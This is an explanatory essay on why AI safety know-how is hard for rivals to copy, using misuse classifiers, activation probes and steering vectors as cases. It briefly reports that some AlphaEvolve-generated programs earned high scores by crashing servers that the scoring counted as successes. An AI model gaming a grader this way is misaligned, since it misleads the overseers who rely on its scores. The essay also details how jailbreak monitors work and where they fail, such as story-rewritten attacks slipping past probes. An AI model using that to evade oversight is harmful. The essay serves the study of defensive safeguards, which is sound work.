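# AI safety know-how that competitors cannot easily copy

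## What it means for safety know-how to resist copying

AI safety know-how is everything a developer needs to make a safety method work in practice, whether or not anyone has written it down. The methods are fairly well known. Developers of large language models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Alongside these models they run classifiers, which are models that sort inputs or outputs into harmful and harmless. They also pay people to attack their systems before misusers do, which is called red-teaming. The companies publish much of this work, but a paper seldom comes with the training data, internal tools or people that made the method work.

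If those missing pieces make safety research hard to copy, companies may have more reason to pay for it. The usual worry is that a company will spend too little on safety research that helps its rivals as much as it helps the company. That worry assumes that research spreads easily, an empirical claim that studies of other industries give reasons to doubt. Private incentives matter a lot here because so much of AI safety is still optional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. It also found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

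### Why economists expect too little research

Economists call something a public good when it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of the benefit. A stable climate is the standard international example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures, while the benefits go partly to everyone else, including companies that spent nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and total spending falls short of what would be best for all of them.

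This argument uses "AI safety" to mean two different goods. One is the outcome, such as a world in which no chatbot has helped anyone make a nerve agent. No company can stop its competitors from benefiting from that outcome. The other is the knowledge of how to bring it about. Knowledge is non-rival too, but its holder can sometimes keep others from using it. Know-how that resists copying is therefore closer to what economists call a club good than to a public good. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods. The outcome remains a public good, so hard-to-copy methods could fix only part of the incentive problem.

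*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), gives the classic account of why knowledge is hard to profit from. Arrow observes that information often costs very little to transmit, so an inventor who sells it to one buyer creates a competitor who can reproduce it at almost no cost. Even the first sale is difficult. If one AI company offers another a better way of catching requests for help with nerve agents, the second company will want to know how it works before paying, and once it knows, it has no need to pay.

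Arrow argued that patents and similar rights help only in part, because using an invention reveals something about it and because employees change firms. He concluded that a market economy will underinvest in research, especially basic research, whose only product is an input to more research. The less often quoted half of his argument is that, to the extent that a firm does keep the value of its discovery to itself, everyone else makes too little use of it. In most industries that means some lost efficiency, but in AI safety it means that users of other companies' models go without the protection.

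None of this implies that companies will do no safety research at all. Sidney Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, reduces the decision to a simple comparison. Let *V* be the total benefit of an invention to society, *S* the share of it that the inventor captures, and *C* the inventor's cost. The inventor goes ahead when

*S* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to develop and is worth $500 million to the world. A developer that captures 3 percent of that value gains $15 million, so it builds the safeguard. At 1 percent, it would gain only $5 million and would not build it. A low share by itself therefore tells us little about whether a safeguard will be built, because much depends on the cost relative to the total benefit.

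Winter points out that the bleak conclusion strictly holds only if rivals copy at once. With any delay, the innovator is the only one with the product for a while, and what it earns in that time may cover the cost. How long copying takes therefore matters about as much as whether it is possible.

### Why knowledge may stay where it is

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the management scholar Eric von Hippel (1994) quotes Arrow's line about cheap transmission and replies that technical information is often expensive to move. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to transfer it to a given place in a form that a given user can apply. By this definition, information in a file that costs nothing to send can still be sticky if the recipient lacks the skills or tools to use it. Stickiness also depends on the holder, who may charge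 for access.

As evidence, von Hippel cites a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 26 international technology transfers. Teece measured the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how about organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures, excluding what was already contained in the blueprints and equipment. That cost averaged 19 percent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent. Both sides were cooperating fully, help that a competitor working from a published paper doesn't get.

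One cause of stickiness is that people cannot fully say what they know. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and his simplest examples are riding a bicycle and swimming. A cyclist relies on a pattern of small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and would fall off if she attended to the acts instead. Similarly, a medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless for diagnosis until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi argues that teachers can pass such skills on only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gap that the instructions leave, and so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. He also grants that close study can reveal parts of a skill, as motion studies do for athletes, though never all of it,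 so working to write a skill down can reduce how much of it stays tacit.

Some safety work seems to depend on knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced reviewer may recognise that a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions is leading towards something harmful, but be able to give only some of her reasons. Polanyi's examples cannot show how much safety work is like this.

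Other knowledge is easy to state, but there is too much of it, and nobody knows in advance which part will matter. Von Hippel quotes a physicist on the difficulty of copying a rival's gravity wave detector. The way the original builder glued on his sensors might be critical, and he might forget to mention that his technician always rests a copy of *Physical Review* on them as a weight. Similarly, a machine learning paper can report the size of the dataset but omit a dull filtering step that turns out to have mattered. Research papers convey well what the economist Richard Nelson, whom von Hippel also cites, called generic knowledge, the understanding of how things work that professionals in a field easily pass to each other. Particular designs and practices are harder to acquire, and a safeguard in daily use depends on a great many of them.

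The obvious reply is that firms fail to copy each other because of secrecy and law, and that the rest is detail. Gabriel Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied a setting in which those barriers were largely absent. He collected 271 questionnaires on 122 attempts to move a successful practice from one unit of a company to another, in eight companies that included Chevron and Rank Xerox. The companies regarded these transfers as a priority. He then estimated how strongly each of nine possible barriers went with difficulty:

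| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the prior knowledge to use the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody can say exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The giving unit lacks motivation | 0.05 |

Of the four barriers missing from the table, three had weights of 0.10 or less and one had a puzzling negative weight. Managers tend to blame jealousy and turf wars, and on these figures they are mostly wrong. The study is correlational and largely omits abandoned transfers, and Szulanski asked the companies to favour cases that had shown signs of difficulty, so it is no guide to how often transfers go badly. He lists some of these limits himself. The study does suggest why transfers go badly when they do. The second barrier seems to arise in AI too, where a developer that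 has applied several rounds of safety training may not know which of them were effective.

In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, a later analysis of 122 internal transfers, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to local conditions, which one might expect to help, made transfers across borders harder. The finding bears on moving a method between AI models.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed R&D managers in 130 industries and found that they considered doing their own research a more effective way to learn about a competitor's new technology than reading about it. On a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), independent research scored highest, at 4.76 for new processes and 5.00 for new products. Publications and technical meetings scored 4.07, and hiring the competitor's R&D staff scored about the same. This is limited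 evidence, because the gaps are under one point, the ratings are opinions, and the respondents worked in American industry in the 1980s. For protecting their own new processes, managers in one group of 67 industries rated patents at 3.0 and both lead time and production experience above 5.

An imitator needs more than knowledge. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a well-known 1986 paper, Teece asks why innovators so often lose to firms that follow them. His main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Teece argues that profiting from an innovation nearly always requires complementary assets such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, and that when the technology is easy to imitate, whoever holds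 those assets tends to win. Some of these assets are generic, like the ordinary machinery used to make running shoes. Others are specialised, meaning that either the innovation or the asset depends on the other, or cospecialised, meaning that each depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it did.

In AI, rented computing power is a highly generic asset, whereas a monitoring tool and the one model it was built for are close to cospecialised. Teece's examples also suggest that whoever invents a safeguard won't necessarily keep the advantage. A large competitor with plenty of users, computing power and safety staff may need little beyond the paper and may even produce a better version, while a small developer with the same paper may make almost no progress. How well a method resists copying therefore depends on who is copying it, so calling it "hard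 to copy" is incomplete without specifying for whom.

### Tacit, model-specific, data-bound or merely secret

Tacit information is only a subset of sticky information, as von Hippel notes in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, but people often use "tacit" for any knowledge that fails to spread. For AI safety, it helps to separate four cases.

| Case | Example in AI safety | What a rival still lacks after a full explanation |
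|---|---|---|
| Tacit | A red-teamer's sense that a slightly odd reply is worth another hour of attack | The practice that produced this sense |
| Model-specific | An activation probe, a small classifier that reads one language model's internal states | A probe that works on the rival's own model |
| Data-bound | A misuse classifier tuned on a company's own user traffic | Comparable traffic |
| Merely secret | The unpublished score at which a classifier blocks a reply | Nothing |

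Know-how protected only by secrecy can be copied once someone discloses it. Teece's example of well-protected technology, the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, seems to belong here, since a competent bottler who had the recipe could presumably follow it. In the other three cases, the know-how remains hard to transfer even after it is disclosed. A company could explain everything it understands about its probe, and a competitor would still have to build its own.

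Data-bound know-how fits this definition least well, because a dataset is easy to copy. A company that handed over its records of past attacks would remove most of the barrier to copying. But publishing a method does not release the data behind it, and a company cannot freely give away user conversations. A rival that wants its own data must first have users, and then collect records as some of them misuse its system.

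A single safeguard can fall under several of these headings at once, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. An observer can see that one developer has a protection and another does not, but not whether the second developer was unable to copy it, was never told how, or never tried. Lack of motivation mattered little in the eight companies Szulanski studied, but those companies had chosen to make transfer a priority. A competitor may not give the same priority to a safeguard that costs money and annoys some customers. Developers also sometimes keep safeguards secret for reasons that aren't commercial. Details of a defence can help attackers, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also advances what models can do, which gives companies and governments a reason to limit how far it spreads.

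### A rival with the paper

We can set aside most of these complications by imagining a rival that has read the paper and wants the same protection for its own model. The question is what the rival must still build, how much that would cost, and how long it would take. The protection counts as the same if the rival's system stops about as many harmful requests as the original does, without refusing many more innocent ones or becoming too expensive to run, even if the code is different. Since the rival has the paper and wants the protection, any remaining work, expense or delay can't be due to indifference or to secrecy that publication would end. It comes from things the paper did not supply.

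Edwin Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984) reports the closest thing to a measure of how hard know-how is to copy. He and his colleagues obtained data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries on the cost of legally imitating 48 new products. The costs included everything from applied research to plant, equipment and the start of marketing. On average, the imitator spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. If knowledge were free to copy, as the simplest models assume, imitators should spend almost nothing on research. Competitors still copied about 60 percent of the patented products within four years, but the innovators went on introducing new ones.

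The same way of measuring works for AI safety, but those percentages do not carry over, because much of the cost of copying a drug or a machine lies in factories and regulatory approval, and a software safeguard needs neither in the same way. A ratio near zero would mean that a published safety method is a public good in the economists' sense, and one near 100 percent would mean that the paper saved its reader almost nothing. The time ratio also matters for users, because a rival that releases its model before it has finished copying a safeguard leaves them unprotected in the meantime.

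Nobody has worked out these ratios for AI safety methods or published a measure of how much safety know-how remains unpublished. The evidence is indirect. Some companies report how much data or labour a safeguard took, some researchers try to rebuild a published method or move a component from one model to another, and some developers describe what they have chosen to withhold. This evidence has known biases. Companies decide what to reveal about themselves, and teams that give up on reproducing a safeguard are less likely to write about it than teams that succeed, so the published record may well make copying look easier than it is.

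## Misuse classifiers built around one model

Rivals can study two detailed papers that Anthropic has published on the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The classifiers are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. The domain here is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without scientific training would need reliable answers to a long series of questions to build such a weapon, so a single answer would be of little help.

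### From written rules to a blocked reply

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That version starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-English list of topics to block and allow. For example, the list for chemical weapons blocks help with producing or dispersing the most dangerous chemicals and allows the chemistry of cooking.

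A language model then turns the list into training data by writing harmful and harmless requests, with replies. It will write the harmful ones because it was trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A second model removes any remaining refusals. The team also translates, paraphrases and otherwise rewrites the examples so that the classifiers learn to recognise a topic in many forms. Finally, it adds harmless material from contractors.

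The team uses this data to train two classifiers, each starting from an ordinary language model. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimating whether the finished reply will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the reply stops there.

A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions from chemistry students. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while holding false alarms under fixed limits on two public datasets: WildChat, which contains real ChatGPT conversations, and OR-Bench, which contains many harmless requests that look dangerous.

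For an early prototype, the team favoured robustness so heavily that the system refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, by the team's estimate. None of their reports contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

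For a later version that covered only chemical weapons, the team lengthened the list of harmless topics, added training data and reset the thresholds. That version refused 95 percent of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people attacked a public demonstration over seven days and that one of them found a universal jailbreak.

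The paper's appendix also gives tips that are easy to miss, the kind of detail that von Hippel's physicist expected builders to forget to mention. For example, low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. It also helps to start from a language model that has not yet had safety training, probably because safety training gives a model its own boundary between harmful and harmless, which may not match the written rules.

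Some details of the method varied between classifiers. Automatically generated attacks improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the chemical weapons version because the harmless examples that came with them looked too much like harmful ones. A rival that copied the prototype's recipe could have ended up with a worse chemical weapons classifier. Sharma and colleagues add that they did not test all of their tips in controlled experiments. Szulanski found the same uncertainty about causes in ordinary companies.

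### A cheap check on everything and an expensive check on a little

The 2025 classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, so they could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the prompt. The new classifier had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the older design but cost 50 percent more to run.

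To bring the cost down, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one finds suspicious. The final system works like this:

1. An activation probe on Claude's internal states scores every exchange while Claude writes the reply.
2. For most exchanges the score stays low, and nothing more happens.
3. About 5.5 percent of traffic scores high enough to go to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model.
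4. The system combines the two scores and blocks the reply if the result is above a threshold.

The formula for combining them is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the larger classifier gives it −3. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, so a strongly negative score from the classifier can outweigh a positive one from the probe. The exact weights don't seem critical, since the team found that equal weights did nearly as well.

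The cascade works because the probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier instead of refusing them. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, provided the larger classifier clears them. In live traffic, the system flagged about 0.05 percent of queries, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe escalated.

Combining the scores also makes the system more accurate. When the team ranked jailbreak attempts by each classifier's suspicion score, the rankings from the probe and the larger classifier were less alike than those from two text-reading classifiers. This is probably because the model's internal states carry information that the text does not, so the two kinds of classifier make different mistakes.

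### How the probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, *w* for the weights, and *b* for a constant. A standard function converts the score *z*ₜ into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For a version of Google's open Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

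The formula also shows why a probe is specific to one model. Each weight in *w* applies to one position in that model's activations, and the same position in another company's model means something else. A rival who stole *w* would have little use for it without a way to translate between the two models.

Two further steps make the probe accurate enough to use. One is smoothing. A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so during training the team averages each score with the 15 before it:

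*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that blends in each new score, which requires it to store only one number.

The other step is a weighted loss, the loss being the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two conversations with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore multiplies the error at each token by a weight:

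weightₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*)

The sum covers every scored token in the exchange, and the constant *τ* (the "temperature") controls how uneven the weights are. The team set it to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. Low scores in an innocent opening therefore barely affect the training, even if the conversation later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large penalty, as it should, because one alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

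Without smoothing or weighting, the probe let through the most attacks. When it used both, along with activations from every layer, about 1.4 percent of a stored set of jailbreak attempts succeeded. That nearly matched the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

### How well the system held up

Anthropic paid people to attack each version and try to get answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

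| System | Running cost (older design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model as first stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

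Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the single exchange classifier needs.

The cost saving is large and fairly easy to verify, at least for Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests, because the counts are so small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four weaknesses. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, chance alone would reduce that to one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the target questions between rounds. The absence of a universal jailbreak may only mean that the right people had not yet tried. Bounty hunters also found none in the version with a small language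 model as its first stage, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The older design's refusal rate appears as 0.38 percent in some places and 0.073 percent in others because the two figures measure different things in different systems. The 0.38 percent figure is for the chemical weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points over the unguarded model in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant.

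The 0.073 percent figure comes from a later implementation of the same design, which had rules for all four kinds of weapon, different classifiers, and thresholds set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. Cunningham and colleagues measured it as the share of production traffic the system refused in its first week. Neither paper shows how much of the gap is due to the different thresholds and how much to chance in the smaller sample.

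The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports an 87 percent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05. Measured from 0.073, the fall is about 32 percent. The two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

### What the papers leave out

The table below covers the final system and the parts of the 2025 paper it builds on. Neither paper mentions releasing anything in the right-hand column.

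| Part | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A probe on all layers, the larger classifier's base model, the formula that combines them | The size and layer count of the Claude models, the engineering changes that made the pipeline faster |
| Loss | The full formula, with tests of alternatives | Nothing important |
| Settings | The 16-token window, the temperature, the 0.55 and 0.45 weights | The production thresholds, the learning rate, the rate of the running average |
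| Calibration data | WildChat, which is public, and the 0.1 percent target used in experiments | The live traffic used for the final check |
| Written rules | The 2025 rules for chemical weapons | The production rules for all four kinds of weapon |
| Training data | The recipe for generating it | The examples themselves |
| Red-team records | Counts, hours, rewards and scoring method | The eight target questions and the attack transcripts, including a test set of about 7,000 exchanges |
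| Weights | None | The probe, the classifiers and Claude itself |

The length of the right-hand column is a poor guide to how much work a rival would face. The production thresholds are secret, but they would hardly help a rival, which has to set thresholds for its own classifiers. The probe's weights are useless without Claude's activations. With people who know the subject, a rival could use the published chemical weapons rules as a template for the missing ones. It could also generate its own training data if it had a capable model without refusal training. The attack transcripts look harder to replace, since a rival would have to persuade many people to attack its system.

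Other gaps appear only once a classifier is in service. During the bounty programme for the prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful reply, but the surrounding software kept sending text to the user for up to 128 more tokens. A company also has to remember to switch the classifier on wherever people use the model. Even Anthropic, which invented the method and had all the know-how in the table, failed to do this. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors.

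Each new model also needs its own probe. Anthropic used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 for its probe experiments and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. Keeping up isn't easy even for Anthropic, which invented the method. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

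A newer safeguard may reduce this burden by having the model check its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that Anthropic adds after each reply, asking Claude to assess whether the conversation was harmful. With Claude Fable 5, the method identified 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do. A rival could easily try the method, but the results would depend on how good its own model was.

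### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind, a rival, had read the papers when it built its own probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models. The findings informed probes that Google has since put into service. The case is an imperfect test of copying, because the team wanted protection against a different danger and checked only prompts, not replies.

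Their main debt to Anthropic is to an earlier post, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which the company published in 2025. The post dealt with a weakness of simple probes, which average a model's activations over the whole prompt. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage gets lost in the average. Anthropic's team kept the simple training method but changed how the probe scored new prompts. It updated a running average after each token,

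average after token *t* = 0.5 × score of token *t* + 0.5 × previous average,

and took the highest value that the average reached anywhere in the prompt. The post also showed that such a probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade, cutting the cost by more than 10 times without much loss of accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues used this probe as one of their baselines, with the same value of 0.5, and cited the post for its work on cascades. They describe *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published the same month, as concurrent work, so they probably built their system without that paper's loss function or all-layer probe.

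They had to make everything else themselves. They trained on activations from a single middle layer of Gemini, using 3,175 examples. Most of these were either short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had selected and labelled or ordinary harmless prompts. Anthropic's post used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. Those prompts would have helped little in recognising cyberattacks even if Anthropic had released them.

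Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the team tested the probes on attacks buried in huge amounts of code. A simple averaging probe missed 99 percent of them. The running-average probe borrowed from Anthropic missed fewer than 2 percent, but it raised false alarms on almost 14 percent of harmless long prompts and on 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its overall error, in which false alarms on everyday prompts counted most, was higher than the simple probe's.

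This comparison may be a little unfair to Anthropic's design. In a side experiment on Google's open Gemma 2 model, the team's linear probe scored a median of 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier study had reached 0.94 with a closely related method. Kramár and colleagues think their probe did worse because they had tuned their training software for larger probes. If the same problem affected the main experiments, the running-average probe might have done better if Anthropic had trained it. Either way, a skilled team got poor results from a very simple published method.

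Training on long prompts worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive, so the team changed the probe instead. The new design averages the scores within every stretch of ten tokens, using weights that the probe learns, and takes the highest average as its result. It missed 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of the harmless ones, although it was trained only on short prompts.

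Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's. The probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and only uncertain cases go to a larger model. The larger model is an ordinary copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions, so it needs no training data of its own. The cascade sent fewer than a tenth of prompts to the larger model and made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error margins overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

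The team also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs automatically. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from a standard design, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 variants and closed roughly half the gap between that design and a perfect score. It independently found an idea the researchers had developed by hand, using the highest score in a prompt instead of an average. The best variant performed about as well as the team's chosen probe.

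An automated search of this kind could make a published design less valuable, because a rival with enough computing power could find a similar one without the paper. The rival would still need labelled examples and a reliable way to score the results. Kramár and colleagues warn that setting up the search took a lot of work. When they used AlphaEvolve for the related task of writing better test attacks, some early versions earned high scores by crashing the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing reply as a success.

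None of these probes is close to solving the problem. The chosen design missed 42 percent of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories to get past the monitor. That figure is a poor basis for comparing Google's work with Anthropic's, because requests for help with cyberattacks look very much like ordinary security work, and the two companies used different tests.

### What crossed over and what each company built for itself

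The ideas spread between the companies quickly and with little effort. Within about a year of Anthropic's post, a competitor's researchers were using its running-average probe as a standard comparison, and both companies were monitoring live traffic with probes that need little compute.

It is harder to say how much of this Google copied. Researchers were training probes on neural networks by 2016, and cascades go back at least to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI was already using a quick topic filter to decide which conversations needed a closer look. Google and Anthropic also settled on similar ways of averaging scores over short stretches of text, apparently without seeing each other's final designs. Google might well have built much the same system if Anthropic had published nothing, in which case the paper saved it less work than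 the resemblance suggests.

Each company built its own labelled examples, trained probes, thresholds, test sets and training software. Some practical advice from one company did not apply to the other. Anthropic's team recommends recomputing activations during training, because storing them for every layer of a model creates a bottleneck. Google's team recommends saving them to disk, which is practical because its probes use only one layer. Each recommendation seems right for the company that made it, so a third developer would have to know which company's situation its own resembled.

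Adopting the published design was easier than making it work on a different model, with different data and much longer prompts. How much effort that took is unknown, since neither company reports the hours or money it spent. Google is also about as well equipped as a rival could be, with its own model, its own security experts and plenty of computing power. A company that rents access to another developer's model usually cannot see the model's activations, so it could not build a probe even if it had every paper.

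## Moving probes and steering vectors from one model to another

A rival would need a translation between Claude's internal states and its own model's to use Claude's probe. Researchers have built this kind of translation between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and used it to move probes and steering vectors from one model to another. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal states that a developer adds or removes to change the model's behaviour.

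Steering vectors are simple to make. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes one that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. The researchers ran 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests through the model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting direction roughly represents "this request is harmful", and strengthening it makes refusals more likely.

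### Why the parts do not fit

A probe from a model with 4,096 activations per layer has no weights for the extra activations of a larger model.

The best layer to probe also differs between models. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer whose activations best predicted whether a model was about to take a harmful action. It was layer 21 of 34 in the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Ministral 3, but layer 20 of 40 in the 14-billion-parameter version, which is earlier relative to depth.

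Even when the size and layer match, the coordinates may differ, because two models can store the same information in different combinations of activations.

### Translating between two models

The usual solution is an affine map, which multiplies one model's activations by a grid of numbers and adds an offset:

*a*′ ≈ *W* *a* + *c*

Here *a* is model A's activations on a prompt, *a*′ is model B's activations on the same prompt, *W* is the grid and *c* is the offset. To fit the map, researchers run the same prompts through both models and choose the *W* and *c* that minimize the squared error.

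Suppose each model has only two activations, *W* has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and *c* is (3, 1). The map then turns A's activations (*p*, *q*) into (*q* + 3, 2*p* + 1), so B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, with *p* doubled and a constant added to each. Suppose also that A's probe subtracts 2 from the first activation and flags the prompt if the result is positive.

| Prompt | Activations in A | Activations in B | A's probe used directly on B | A's probe after translating back to A |
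|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | (4, 9) | 2 (flagged) | 2 (flagged) |
| Harmless | (1, 5) | (8, 3) | 6 (flagged) | −1 (not flagged) |

The probe flags both prompts when used directly on B, and it scores the harmless one higher. Translating B's activations back into A's coordinates makes the probe work again.

A steering vector goes from A to B, and the offset drops out. A direction is the difference between two points, and since the map adds the same offset to both, subtracting one from the other cancels it:

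*d*′ = *W* *d*

If adding (1, 0) makes A refuse more, the matching vector in B is (0, 2).

Three prompts are enough to find the six numbers in this toy map, as long as their activations do not lie on one line. A full map between two layers with 4,096 activations each has about 17 million numbers, and it is never exact. Bonás and colleagues simplify the problem by keeping only the 256 directions along which each model's activations vary most.

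The prompts used to fit a map can all be harmless. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) fitted their maps on 27,000 encyclopedia passages and image captions, then used them to transfer safety vectors from language models to image and video generators. A developer that received both a vector and a map could therefore apply the vector without collecting harmful examples.

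### How well the transfers work

Most experiments use models from one family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in similar ways. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, both tiny by current standards. Across eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were on average about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. The team also moved steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, two of Google's open models. These vectors change the language a model replies in, and after the transfer they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

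Chen and colleagues also measured how much computing a developer can save by reusing a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. Starting from a smaller model's autoencoder cut the computing needed to train an accurate one for a larger model by 30 to 50 percent, after counting the computing used to fit the map. Even with full access to two closely related models, then, at least half of the computing was still needed.

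Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped refusal vectors between two open Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, without a map. This was possible because the two models have the same number of activations per layer. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, attacks on the 14B model succeeded 81.2 percent of the time. That rate fell to 43.9 percent with the model's own vector and to 34.5 percent with the 32B model's vector. For the 32B model, the rate fell from 83.3 percent to 72.6 percent with its own vector and to 76.9 percent with the 14B model's vector. Using the other model's vector changed scores on general tests by about two points at most.

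It isn't clear why the swap worked, because two models of the same size need not use the same coordinates. The comparison also lacked a random vector, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from simply disturbing the model. When Poppi and colleagues ran this control on the image generator Qwen-Image, adding a random vector cut the share of unsafe images from 38.4 to 22.2 percent, but the images became worse and matched their captions less well.

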